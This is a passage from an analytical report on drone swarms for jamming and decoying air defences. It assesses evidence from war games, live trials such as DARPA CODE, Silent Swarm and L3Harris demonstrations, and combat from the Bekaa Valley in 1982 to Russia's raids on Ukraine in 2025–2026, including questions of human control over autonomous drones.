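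If the internal links fail too, the drones can either keep their last assignments or choose new ones without consulting each other. In the earlier example, there are thirty jobs, ten for each radar, and 26 drones remain. If they keep their old jobs, four jobs (13%) go undone. If each drone picks a job at random, some pick the same one, and on average 41% of the jobs go undone. Keeping the old assignments therefore works better than choosing independently at random, at least while the radars stay the same.

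When one radar goes silent and another starts up behind a hill, a swarm following its old plan keeps ten drones jamming the silent radar and none jamming the new one. Trained software could do better than random guessing by predicting what nearby drones will choose, if its training included similar failures. Drones could also observe their neighbours or detect their jamming to infer which tasks they have taken. But a drone near one end of the arc may still have no information about what has happened at the other.

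### Jammers and decoys in the Mitchell Institute's games

In the simulations the mission is fixed in advance, but *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes what military planners did when they could choose it themselves. Collaborative combat aircraft are drones that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed jets. In July 2023 the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, asked three teams of specialists from the Air Force and the defence industry to plan air operations for the defence of Taiwan in 2030, with a red team playing China.

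All three teams sent drones ahead of the crewed aircraft, using different mixes of decoys, jammers, sensors and weapon carriers. The first team wanted to confuse the Chinese defences and make them waste missiles, then send in fighters. It planned to use 110 drones with air-to-air missiles and 30 designed for electronic attack, which adds up to 140, although the report gives the total as 130. Some would fly in groups of four to resemble crewed formations.

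The second team used its first drones to provoke the defences into revealing themselves. It timed a larger attack for when the Chinese aircraft that had responded would be running low on fuel. The third team attacked groups of warships, which can't reload their missiles at sea. Its jamming drones would first prompt the ships to switch on their radars, so that other drones and fighters could locate and strike them.

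Gunzinger and colleagues treat this shared preference for disrupting the defences first as the game's most important finding. They say their conclusions rest on the teams' choices. The game is therefore good evidence that experienced planners, offered such drones, would use them as decoys and jammers before risking pilots, but much weaker evidence that the defences would fail.

The organisers had also decided what the drones could do. Players chose from ten designs developed for an earlier game because they had no time to create their own. The lowest price band ran from $2 million to $15 million per drone. The electronic attack design was very hard for radar to detect and could fly 3,000 nautical miles, or about 5,600 km. The commander's small drones could travel about 40 km to their target area and back. If the designs in the game could not be built at those prices, the teams' plans would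 need fewer drones or a much larger budget, and the finding about how to use them would show only what players would prefer to do.

Two assumptions about the opponent also mattered. The report argues that an adversary can't reliably tell how each drone is equipped and must treat them all as threats. In the earlier missile calculation, a defence that recognised three quarters of the decoys more than halved the number of armed drones that got through. The first team also expected Chinese command to be inflexible and to discourage initiative. A Chinese commander who recognised the decoys, held fire and waited for the fighters would defeat much of the plan. Holding fire would be dangerous against drones that carry missiles, but far less so against the unarmed drones in the coastal mission.

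The red team launched large missile attacks on American air bases, and the other teams responded by scattering their drones across small sites in Japan and the Philippines. Fuel, weapons and people then had to reach those sites under attack. This result deserves more confidence than the others because it came from an opponent's move, and it would hold even if the drones performed worse than expected.

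The players also argued about human control. The first team wanted people to review the drones' sensor data before clearing them to attack, and discussed at length when the drones might act alone. Members of the second team warned that constantly involving people in decisions could limit the drones wherever an enemy could cut long-distance communications. They thought the drones could do more on their own if the drones had suitable rules of engagement and shared information with each other.

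Some players considered links of about 80 km between drones adequate, as long as one or two drones in each group carried a longer-range radio. Those links would be less protected from jamming than the short ones in the arc. A drone has no distance advantage over a jammer when both are 80 km from the receiver, so the links would depend on directional antennas, frequency hopping or something similar. The players dealt with unreliable communications by combining better links with more autonomy. Their discussion shows why officers are drawn to mission-level control, but a planning exercise like this can't show whether the drones would do what the officers meant.

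The Aviationist's *Wargame Shows How CCAs Could Take On China* (2025) describes a 2024 exercise in the institute's series, also with Air Force and industry teams, in which drones harassed Chinese forces and gave them difficult choices about what to target. Mitchell Institute's *Logistics While Under Attack* (2025), on the third exercise, examines how to supply forces under attack. Repeating the exercises strengthens the evidence, but the same institute ran them and recruited players from similar organisations.

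Those organisations have an interest in the answer. *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says the Mitchell Institute is part of the Air & Space Forces Association, which also publishes the magazine. It also reports participants' view that the drones made China use large numbers of missiles. Executives from two drone manufacturers, Kratos and General Atomics, took part in the discussion when the institute launched its 2024 report. Their involvement doesn't show who paid for the game, but the report's advice to buy these drones in large numbers without reducing the demand for advanced fighters would suit both the Air Force and its suppliers.

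### Claims of decisive swarms over Taiwan

In The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*, David Ochmanek, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, says that large swarms of autonomous drones proved decisive in modelling of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Some of that modelling involved the Air Force.

The drones in such studies don't always attack air defences. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, summarises a 2020 RAND report in which hundreds of cheap, networked drones help to win by finding the ships of an invasion fleet and guiding long-range missiles towards them. That result could hold even if small jammers proved useless against radars, so it isn't evidence that a jamming swarm would work.

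The assumptions behind the military's classified war games, and even the results, also aren't transparent to the public, according to a CSIS report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. CSIS ran its own unclassified game of a war over Taiwan 24 times. Repeating a game can show whether a result depends on one unusual decision, but all 24 runs could share a mistaken assumption about a weapon. When a game's assumptions aren't public, a claim that swarms were decisive is a reason to investigate further but a poor basis for predicting a battle.

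CNAS reached a more cautious conclusion in its own study, which combined a tabletop exercise with research on recent wars. It found that China was better placed than the United States or Taiwan to use drones if an invasion began when the study was written. Distance was a large part of the reason, because American drones would need long range and endurance, which make them expensive. The study also noted that Russia could copy Ukrainian innovations and then produce drones on a scale that Ukraine couldn't match. A war game that gives only one side a new kind of swarm leaves out the possibility that the other side will copy it and produce more.

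### Defending against a swarm

*Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) describes a CNAS exercise that reversed the usual roles by putting American forces under attack. Three teams of players defended bases against Chinese drones. The organisers scripted the attacks, so the Chinese side could not adapt. General funding for CNAS's defence programme supported the report, and the company Obviant supported a separate analysis of military budgets.

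In one simulated attack, about 220 small drones, some carried by five larger ones, attacked radars and missile launchers on a Japanese island. The drones carried explosives and did not jam anything, but they aimed at the same parts of an air defence that a jamming swarm would. The organisers assumed that the whole group could repair its network after losses. The exercise therefore shows how such a swarm might affect the defenders, but not whether it could keep communicating under jamming.

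The defenders had enough weapons to handle the first two attacks on the island, which was small enough for their positions to protect each other. On the much larger Philippine island of Mindanao, the air bases were roughly 160 km apart and there weren't enough defences for all of them. In the earlier missile arithmetic, if the defence splits its 36 shots equally between two bases that can't help each other, and all 24 armed drones and 48 decoys attack one base, an average of 19.2 armed drones get through, compared with 14.4 when all the shots are available.

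Pettyjohn and Campbell concluded that most strikes would suppress American forces without destroying them. Repeated attacks would keep the defenders busy and use up their interceptors. They also expected drones to saturate defences that engage them one at a time, because those defences would either run out of interceptors or fail to aim at the next drone quickly enough.

The scenario made shortages likely because it began 42 days into a war, when both sides had used up most of their advanced long-range missiles and interceptors. The organisers estimated the ranges of the imagined Chinese drones from similar existing systems. Shorter ranges would put fewer bases at risk, and fuller stocks would let the defenders hold out longer, but weapons that engage one target at a time would still be limited by that. A high-power microwave weapon that worked as hoped could change the result more, because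 it can disable several drones at once and a swarm that flies close together to protect its radio links is easier to hit.

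## What live trials have shown

In a live trial, a weak battery, a badly placed antenna or a lost message can spoil the result. Most simulations leave such faults out. But the organisers of a live trial still choose the opponent and the conditions, and often only the company that makes the equipment publishes an account.

None of the trials below covers the whole coastal mission. In the closest one, real jammers worked against real radars, but the company disclosed almost nothing about how the drones coordinated. The best-documented test of coordination involved no jamming.

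### Small jammers against real radars

In July 2020 the Royal Air Force and Leonardo, an Italian defence company, flew a group of small drones against ground radars that stood in for an enemy air defence. The drones carried a modified BriteCloud, a jammer the size of a drinks can that RAF jets normally eject to draw missiles away. According to TWZ's *RAF Tests Swarm Loaded With BriteCloud Electronic Warfare Decoys*, the standard version creates false echoes. A drone can keep the device in the air for longer and use it more than once.

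Valpolini (2020), in *Leonardo Electronic Warfare capability at the heart of Royal Air Force*, reproduces the company's announcement that the drones overwhelmed the radars "with electronic noise". The announcement omits the number of drones, as Jennings noted in *Leonardo demos swarming drones for RAF*. It also omits the drones' distance from the radars, the radars' power and whether the radars changed frequency. Leonardo later removed the announcement from its website, and TWZ could not establish why.

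The distance matters most, because a real air defence may not let the drones come as close as they did in the trial. The accounts also mention no aircraft for the jamming to hide, and burn-through range can't be measured without one. The trial does suggest that a small drone can carry enough transmitting power to disturb some radar at some distance, which was in doubt because of the limits on batteries and antennas.

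The trial is much weaker evidence about swarming. The announcement describes the drones as "remotely-piloted" and their payloads as "programmed and navigated to work collaboratively". The drones may have divided the work among themselves in flight, or engineers may equally have planned every route and transmission beforehand, which would make the group a salvo rather than a swarm. Leonardo called the trial a step towards proving an autonomous swarm, so it did not claim to have flown one.

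The RAF was encouraged all the same. Its head described his vision for swarming drones as "futuristic and ambitious" (Jennings, *RAF to expand swarming drone capabilities*).

### Flying on without the commander

DARPA's CODE programme dealt with what drones do when orders stop arriving. DARPA's *CODE* contrasts the programme's single supervisor with the crews of existing drones, most of which each needed a pilot and a sensor operator, as well as analysts on the ground.

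The tests grew slowly. Early flights combined two real aircraft with four virtual ones, which were simulated in software but took part in the same mission, according to the trade news site GovConWire. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in the Arizona desert with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. DARPA (2019) reports that the final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones over four runs.

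In the 2018 CODE tests, a human commander gave the aircraft their objectives and supervised them at first. The organisers then denied them communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The aircraft still found targets and carried out simulated attacks, including on targets that appeared without warning. Before CODE, a drone that lost its link went back to its last programmed mission, whereas the CODE aircraft could share what they found and change the plan together.

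Once the link failed, the aircraft had only the objectives the commander had already given them. DARPA says they "retained mission plan intent", but that measures success against the original order. To test whether the commander was still in charge, the organisers would have had to cut the link, change the situation, for example by sending a rescue helicopter into the area, and record what the aircraft did. DARPA's accounts describe new targets and threats, but nothing that would have made a commander want to stop the mission.

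The opposing air defence was also simulated. The Tigershark drones used in the trial had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, so the organisers scaled the threats to match. If they did this by shrinking distances, they also made the radio links between the drones shorter and stronger.

Four runs is also a small sample. A system that succeeds only 47% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding four times in a row, so even four successes would not rule out a high failure rate. CODE is good evidence that six aircraft can keep cooperating without a commander, but it provides no evidence on whether they could jam a radar, because they were standing in for aircraft that drop weapons.

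### An opponent who can react

The US Navy's Silent Swarm event includes human defenders who change their methods between runs, which the RAF and CODE accounts do not describe. The event runs for two weeks every summer on and around Lake Huron, and participants mount sensors, jammers and radios on small drones, boats and underwater craft. NSWC Crane, the Navy laboratory that runs it, began with a tabletop game in December 2021 and held the first live event in 2022.

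According to NSWC Crane, some sessions at that first event tested whether communications could hold up, and others tried to break them. Up to a dozen technologies then worked together towards one goal. Participants could change their software or tactics before the next run, and an on-site simulation team ran hundreds of experiments to help them choose what to try. In 2025, teams attacked and defended sites around a bay while government observers collected data, according to the Michigan National Guard's *Silent Swarm 25 brings innovation, experimentation to Alpena* (2025).

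DefenseScoop's *Navy downselects next slate of technologies for ‘Silent Swarm’ series* describes one scenario based on the *Odyssey*. The Greek team had to find a "high value unit" on the lake and disable it with a digital payload, while the Trojan team used its own equipment to stop them. An opposing team like this can expose a weakness that a scripted defence would not.

The event grew from 17 technologies in 2022 to more than 30 in 2023, the latter by NSWC Crane's count. *NSWC Crane hosts international participants in all-domain, electromagnetic warfare testing event* (Oh, 2024) gives 50 for 2024. These figures count pieces of equipment, not how many drones cooperated at once. In the most elaborate combination Oh describes, an uncrewed boat deployed a drone and an underwater craft, and all three carried equipment for sensing or using the radio spectrum.

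Much of the equipment is at an early stage. The Pentagon rates technologies from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for systems proven in operations, and Silent Swarm concentrates on levels 2 to 5. The organisers care more about testing payloads than vehicles, so they sometimes attach the equipment to borrowed craft with duct tape and zip ties. A good result might justify more development, but it would not show that an armed force could rely on thirty such drones launched at night.

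TWZ's *Silent Swarm Exercise Accelerates Navy's Path To Distributed Electronic Warfare Future* (2024) lists distributed jamming and false targets among the aims the Navy published a year earlier. Public accounts give few results. According to Janes, participants receive a written report with comments from the assessors, the radio spectrum managers and the simulation team. DefenseScoop reports that some technologies have led to contract opportunities with special operations forces, the Marine Corps and the Air Force. Officials evidently saw promise in those technologies, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were jammers, sensors or radios.

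The rules of the event also limit what it can show about human control. *U.S. Navy Silent Swarm 26 Exercise to get underway at Michigan NADWC* (2026), a public notice for the July 2026 event, states that crewed vessels will stay near all the uncrewed craft "for control and safety". This is sensible on a lake that other people use, but it means that someone can intervene in a way the coastal commander cannot.

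### Sensing, rerouting and jamming in 2026

The American defence company L3Harris made the most ambitious claims of 2026, which involve three products. L3Harris' *DECEPTOR* (2025) describes a small radio payload for drones, vehicles and boats that can detect, locate, deceive or jam transmitters. DiSCO is a network that combines data from many such sensors. Hivemind, from the company Shield AI, is software that flies an aircraft and chooses its route.

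In March, L3Harris (2026) announced that DiSCO and Hivemind had worked together in a simulation that included real hardware. In April, L3Harris (2026) reported that Deceptor payloads on several drones had located and jammed transmitters during a US Army experiment. In July, L3Harris (2026) announced the first flight of DiSCO with Hivemind. L3Harris' *A Collaborative Capstone* (2026), published in August, describes Deceptor on K1000 drones at an Army exercise in California and again reports jamming.

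| Announcement | Setting | Did the company report jamming? | Did it say that no person intervened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3Harris, March | Simulation with real hardware | No | Yes |
| L3Harris, April | US Army experiment | Yes | No |
| L3Harris, July | Flight on a test range | No | Yes, for sensing, analysis and response |
| L3Harris, August | US Army exercise | Yes | No |

No announcement mentions both jamming and the absence of human intervention. The April and August announcements call the electronic warfare "autonomous", but that could mean either that a soldier approves each use of the jammer or that a soldier authorised certain kinds of target beforehand. In April an L3Harris executive spoke of reducing the burden on operators, which implies that there are still operators but fits either arrangement.

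Other articles have claimed more than L3Harris reported. Live in the Future's *The Navy Has 160 Electronic Warfare Jets and No Replacement* states that "No human operator was in the loop" for the electronic warfare decisions in the April experiment, which L3Harris did not say. The article also claims that the payload did the work of a $67 million jet, although it later concedes that nobody has published data on how Deceptor performs against Chinese or Russian air defences. In July РБК-Украина reported that drones had detected and neutralised threats without people, but the L3Harris announcement it cited reports no jamming.

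In the July flight, drones with Deceptor payloads flew ahead, detected unfamiliar transmissions and worked out their characteristics. They passed the data through DiSCO, and Hivemind, aboard a drone called Green Wolf, used it to choose a safe zone and send the drones behind through that zone. According to the Polish technology site Chip.pl, sensors in such a network can share the work, with one drone detecting a signal, a second finding its direction and a third confirming where it comes from.

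This partly addresses the coastal commander's problem with radars missing from her signal library. Software that can describe an unfamiliar signal in flight and keep other drones away from it would be useful even if it never identified the radar.

Avoiding a radar is much easier than jamming it. A radar relies on a weak echo, so a drone can often detect the radar's signal before the radar detects the drone, and turn away without coming close. Green Wolf carried electronic attack equipment in July, but L3Harris reported no use of it.

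A mistake in choosing what to jam is also more serious than a mistake in choosing a route. If the software mistakes a harmless transmitter for a threat and flies around it, the drones lose some time and battery, but if it jams that transmitter, it may cut off radio contact with a rescue helicopter or a friendly unit. The July flight is therefore reasonable evidence that a commander could leave route changes to the software, but almost no evidence that she could let it choose what to jam.

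The claim that the drones rerouted "without human intervention" covers only what happened between detection and the new route. People chose the aircraft, the range and the scenario. L3Harris did not say who had defined a safe zone, whether anyone could have overruled the software, or how many drones and transmitters took part. Shield AI (2026) published the same text, so it is not a separate account.

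The jamming in April and August is also hard to assess, because L3Harris did not define "neutralize" when it wrote that the drones had jammed radio-frequency threats "to neutralize" them. The threats could have been radars, radios or other jammers. They may have stopped working or just lost some of their signal, and whoever judged the result may have watched the screen of the jammed equipment or measured the power reaching it. For the transports, the useful result would be that a radar could not guide a missile at an aircraft at a stated distance.

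In its August text, L3Harris adds that Deceptor had shown the same abilities in several Army experiments during the year. Repetition makes a fluke less likely, and the company would probably not have said this if the Army had seen the equipment fail every time. But L3Harris selected and described all of these events. A short Army report giving the number of attempts and failures would be better evidence than another company announcement.

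### Eight drones

The British Army's trials better show the scale at which armed forces now test swarms. Dstl put the number of drones at eight in a September 2026 statement, and describes eight weeks of experiments and field trials since May. Two industry teams supplied competing systems, one of them BlueBear, which had also worked on the RAF's jamming trial six years earlier. Soldiers now fly the swarm themselves and plan further trials for 2026 and 2027, so this is a less polished but more useful test than a single demonstration for guests.

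The statement doesn't mention an opponent or jamming. Larger groups have flown, including Perdix and the drones in DARPA's OFFSET exercises, but those flights are mainly relevant to how many drones one person can supervise. The British swarm's eight drones are still few for an army that wants a usable system, and under the coastal commander's stop conditions they would be too few to continue her mission.

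Thirty drones are harder to coordinate than eight. Eight drones form 28 pairs that might need to exchange messages, while thirty form 435. Against three radars, eight drones have only 65,536 possible plans, few enough for a small computer to check them all. A group of eight can therefore work well without the shortcuts that engineers have tried in simulation.

### Weapons that hit many drones at once

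Trials of defences have produced more impressive numbers. In April 2025 the British Army tested a weapon that fires intense radio waves at drones to disrupt or damage their electronics. Ruitenberg (2025) reports in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* that soldiers at a range in Wales brought down two swarms in one engagement and more than 100 drones across all the trials. The weapon reaches up to 1 km. The government estimates that each shot costs 10 pence, excluding the more than £40 million it has spent on research and development.

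Microwave weapons induce currents and voltage spikes in a drone's wiring, which can disable the flight controller or the power supply, according to the trade publication Army Recognition. Jammers, by contrast, interfere with signals that a drone needs, so a drone that can navigate and decide for itself may keep operating. Mission-level control helps a swarm survive the loss of its radio link, but it does not protect the drones from microwave weapons.

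In August 2025 the American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas microwave weapon at a military site in Indiana. Epirus (2025) says the weapon disabled all 61 drones in five scenarios, including 49 with a single pulse. Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025) describes the 49 as small quadcopters similar to commercial models. SOFX reports that they were of two types and that observers from nine allied countries were present. Axios, the only media outlet there, covered the test in *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025).

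The event was partly a show. Tom's Hardware reports that audience members picked drones for the weapon to bring down while others stayed in the air, and that the operators made one drone fall into a zone they had marked out beforehand. This demonstrates considerable precision, but also how far the seller controlled the conditions. The total of 61 drones makes the success rate look more certain than it is, because one pulse brought down 49 of them, which amounts to one attempt. A weapon that succeeded in only 55% of scenarios would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all five.

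If such weapons work in battle, they make saturation attacks less effective, because extra decoys no longer use up the defence's shots. Their main limitation is range. The coastal commander's drones spread out on an arc 10 km from the radar, so a weapon beside the radar with a range of 1 km could not reach them. To have the same effect at 10 km, it would need about a hundred times the power. Defenders could move the weapon forward, but even directly under the arc it would cover only about 2 km of it, or five or six of the thirty drones. In *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, an account by the defence ministry's procurement body, DE&S, the sergeant who operated the British weapon asked for more range and power. For now, these weapons are a much greater threat to explosive drones, which have to reach the radar, than to jamming drones, which can stay back.

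The British result is the more convincing of the two because soldiers operated the weapon and a government reported the outcome, although that government had paid for the weapon and hoped to bring it into service. Ruitenberg gives no size for either swarm. Neither trial shows how the weapons would perform against drones with shielded electronics, which attackers would have good reason to build once the weapons were in use.

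### Jamming under peacetime rules

Organisers of live trials cannot jam freely in peacetime because a transmitter strong enough to blind a radar may also disrupt aircraft, ships and telephones. The notice for Silent Swarm 2026 told local people that the tests would not interfere with other communications in the area. To avoid such interference, organisers can use remote ranges, lower the power or simulate the jamming.

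The US Army simulated jamming in part of a 2026 exercise called Ivy Mass. Its *Emulating the invisible threat* describes a small device that technicians insert into the cable of a vehicle's communications system, where it mimics the effects of jamming without transmitting anything. Soldiers then have to work out whether the cause is a broken cable, a faulty radio or an attack, and switch to another means of communication. This is good training and a fair test of people and procedures, but because no jamming signal crosses the air, it cannot show whether a better antenna or a different position would have saved the link.

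A stronger trial of a jamming swarm is possible within such limits. On a remote range, an aircraft could approach a radar behind the drones while the radar's crew changed frequencies, switched the radar off or compared its readings with those of a second radar. Observers would record the distance at which the crew found the aircraft again. The organisers could then repeat the flight with the same drones on fixed routes to measure how much coordination adds. In some runs, they would cut the commander's link to the drones and introduce a reason to stop, without warning the software's developers.

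Armed forces may already have run some of these tests. They have good reason to keep the results secret, because an opponent could use a published burn-through range to decide where to place its radars. The lack of published figures is therefore not evidence that a trial failed. But without them, the manufacturer's claim is the only public evidence that the jamming worked for the 2020 radars and the 2026 transmitters.

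## What has happened in war

In war, defenders don't follow a script, and crews who lose a battery one night can change their methods the next. But wartime records are worse than those of a good trial, because each side counts its own successes and armed forces keep secret most of what they know about electronic attack. Most parts of the jamming swarm have appeared in combat, usually in different wars and with people doing the work meant for the swarm's software.

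### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

On 9 June 1982 Israel attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a US Air Force staff college study based on open sources, divides the attack into three phases, the first of which used decoy drones. On radar, the drones had roughly the speed and appearance of attacking jets. They approached with the afternoon sun behind them, which made the Syrians' optical sights less useful and pushed the crews towards using radar. The crews switched on their radars and fired most of their available missiles at the drones.

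An Israeli aircraft carrying listening equipment then confirmed that the radars were on and the batteries were reloading, and the second phase began. Jammers on the ground, on helicopters and on aircraft blinded the radars. Artillery shelled the crews, and jets fired missiles that home on radar signals. In the third phase, strike aircraft bombed the remaining radars and launchers.

The accounts differ on how many of the 19 batteries Israel destroyed, and how quickly. Clary reports 17 in ten minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), which draws on an interview with David Ivry, the Israeli air force commander at the time, reports all 19 within two hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* reports 15 and adds that the details are still classified. Even the lowest figure is almost four fifths of the total, and Clary and the magazine report that Israel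 lost no aircraft in the attack.

The Syrians had made this easier by leaving many of their mobile batteries in the same place for more than a year and switching on the radars often, which gave Israel time to learn the positions and the signals. Israeli forces also rehearsed for over a year. Clary warns against drawing general lessons from such an unusual case. Two weeks later, Syria moved new batteries into Lebanon, kept them moving and hidden, and lost them more slowly, which supports his warning. One of their missiles shot down an Israeli jet. The batteries hid in villages while Israeli drones followed them and waited for them to come out, and Ivry believes his aircraft hit three of the four.

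Human control in the Bekaa was about as tight as it could be. The Israeli cabinet approved the attack that morning. Ivry ran it himself from Tel Aviv, with live pictures from the drones and a voice link to his pilots, and he had already changed the plan after learning that five more batteries had arrived. He also had to decide when to jam, because jamming would have drowned out signals he wanted to hear. In a jamming swarm, either the software would have to make that choice or the commander would have to make it before launch.

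### Baghdad, 1991

The United States repeated the decoy phase in the first hours of the 1991 Gulf War. Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015) describes how the US Air Force sent drones that the Navy used for target practice into Iraq, so that Iraqi crews would switch on their radars, which strike aircraft could then attack. Van Geffen (2021) adds that the drones were launched from just south of the Iraqi border, and that the false targets were meant to help the crews of the F-4G, a jet built to hunt radars.

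According to *bqm 74*, on the history site dstorm.eu, the Air Force assigned 38 drones to the mission and launched 37, mostly in groups of three at fixed times. Iraqi aircraft intercepted one group. The other 34 arrived after flying more than 500 km, which took about 48 minutes at their speed. They then circled for up to 20 minutes while Iraqi radars searched for them and coalition jets fired at the radars.

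The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C* claims that these decoys significantly reduced coalition losses. That may be right, but nobody can separate the effect of 37 decoys from the effect of everything else the coalition did. According to Filbert, American helicopters had jammed Iraqi early warning radars in the opening minutes so that other helicopters could destroy them. Defense Media Network's *Desert Storm Was the First and Last War for the F-4G*, citing the official history, credits the F-4G crews with flying 3,942 sorties, firing 1,000 missiles and destroying 200 missile sites over the whole war.

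Iraq's air defences were also weaker than their size suggests. From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* notes that Iraq's roughly 8,000 anti-aircraft guns reportedly worked independently of the main network, which was not designed to meet a massive air assault.

In an example of suppression from the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews resorted after the first few days to firing missiles without turning on their radars, according to a trade magazine report quoted by Arms Control Wonk. The launchers still worked, but without radar guidance the missiles were much less dangerous.

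The decoys over Baghdad were a salvo, as this report uses the term. They flew in timed groups, and the accounts mention no coordination between them in flight. The decoys in the Bekaa also depended on people elsewhere to time the next step. These two cases are strong evidence that commanders can open an air defence by combining decoys and jamming well, but they provide little evidence about whether the drones could have combined them on their own.

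### Russia's mixed raids on Ukraine

Russia has tested saturation on a larger scale than any trial could. According to Unmanned Airspace, which reproduces figures from the Ukraine Air War Monitor, Russia carried out about 56,700 air attacks on civilian targets in Ukraine in 2025, up from 13,300 in 2024. Long-range drones accounted for 96% of the 2025 attacks. The analyst Marcus Welsch compiles the monitor for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, and the Kyiv Dialogue. Its launch and interception figures come largely from the Ukrainian Air Force, so they are one side's count, although a detailed and fairly consistent one.

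The table covers selected months. The August 2025 total comes from Welsch (2025), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol VIII*, and the October total from a news agency report in Daily Sabah (2025). The winter figures come from later issues published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), and the June figures from Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*. The November 2026 figures come from a newsletter, Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*.

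| Month | Long-range drones launched | Share intercepted | Share of decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 4,207 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | – |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | 38% |
| January 2026 | 4,442 | – | about 37% |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | – | about 37% |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90% | – |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82% | probably low |

May 2026 had more drones than any month in the table, roughly 7,500 based on Welsch's statement that June was 23% lower. The numbers vary far more from night to night than from month to month. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* records a peak of 728 drones in one day in July 2025, but no more than 162 in a day in early August.

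The armed drones are mostly of the Shahed type, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran. The decoys are mainly two cheap models called Gerbera and Parodiya. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the cost of a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and that of a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. At the middle of those ranges, decoys that make up 38% of the drones in a raid account for only about 2.5% of the drones' total cost. The case for decoys in the saturation arithmetic rested on this cost advantage. Russian planners evidently accept it, as Frontliner reports plans to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports that Russia also fits reconnaissance equipment or extra transponders to some decoys.

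Decoys also make the interception rate hard to interpret, because shooting one down counts as a success. Konrad Adenauer Foundation figures show that Ukraine intercepted 81% of drones in December 2025 and did not intercept the other 987. About 1,950 of the month's drones were decoys and 3,180 were armed. The interception rate for armed drones could therefore be anywhere from 69%, if all 987 were armed, to 100%, if all were decoys.

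### Whether bigger raids overwhelm the defence

Under the saturation formula, a larger share of attackers gets through once they outnumber the defence's shots. The Ukrainian figures mostly show a smaller share getting through in larger attacks. The average interception rate for drones in June 2026 was 90.1%, but Welsch gives 93% to 96% for the heaviest strikes, such as those on Kyiv on 15 June and 2 and 6 July. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that in some large raids the hit rate fell to 5% of all drones launched, compared with 40% to 50% on days with 100 to 200 drones.

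Those last figures probably describe unusually good days for Russia, since only 19% of December's drones escaped interception. But the direction is the same in both sources. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, by Robert Tollast, also mentions evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones. Tollast blames the lack of software that would let one team plan and direct many drones together.

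Geography is at least as good an explanation. Russia's largest raids often go to Kyiv, where the defences are dense, while smaller raids scatter across regions with fewer guns and interceptors. A hundred drones can therefore saturate a provincial town's defences even if six hundred fail to saturate Kyiv's. The figures don't refute the formula, which depends on the number of shots in one place, but they suggest that Ukraine found enough inexpensive shots around Kyiv to keep the defences there from being saturated.

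Ukraine defends against Russian drones with aircraft, missile units, mobile fire groups, electronic warfare units and drone units, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation considers it crucial to track flight routes and use interceptor drones, which chase and hit the attacking drones. The interception rate rose from 80% in October 2025 to 91.5% in May 2026 as these methods spread, but the published data aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

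Electronic defence is the hardest to assess. The General Staff's totals, as UA.NEWS gives them, combine the drones that Ukrainian units shot down with those they suppressed electronically, and don't separate jamming from spoofing. Defenders can jam or spoof the satellite signals that long-range drones use to navigate, but this interference can also reach civilian navigation receivers.

By November 2026 Russia had partly offset Ukraine's air defences by using faster drones. According to Owl Insight, 2,809 of Russia's 6,421 drones that month, or 44%, were jet-powered. Ukraine shot down 73% of the jets and 89% of the other drones, so jets made up two thirds of those that escaped. The General Staff gives similar rates for the last full week of the month, 77.4% and 91%. A faster drone spends less time within range, which directly reduces the number of shots defenders can take in the saturation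 example. Owl Insight thinks Russia used few decoys that month. If so, Russia may have begun to replace large numbers of cheap drones with faster ones, but nobody has published a count of November's decoys.

Ukraine still ran short of expensive interceptors. It stopped 44% of the ballistic missiles in the strike of 15 June 2026, 17% on 2 July and none on 6 July. Welsch attributes the decline to depleted stocks. Decoy drones were probably not the main reason stocks ran low. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation suggested in its report on April that heavy American use of interceptors during the war with Iran may have left fewer for Ukraine. Iran launched thousands of drones at cities, airfields and oil facilities in that war, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article The Straits Times reprinted from *The Economist*. A saturation attack on one country can therefore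 weaken another's defences by using up interceptors that both need.

Russia aimed its raids mainly at power stations, transport and cities. The drones had to get past air defences, but suppressing those defences so that aircraft could follow was not the main purpose. People chose the targets. The raids are the best available evidence on decoys and saturation, but they provide little evidence on jamming and none of drones reorganising themselves in flight.

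### Ukraine's campaign against Russian air defences

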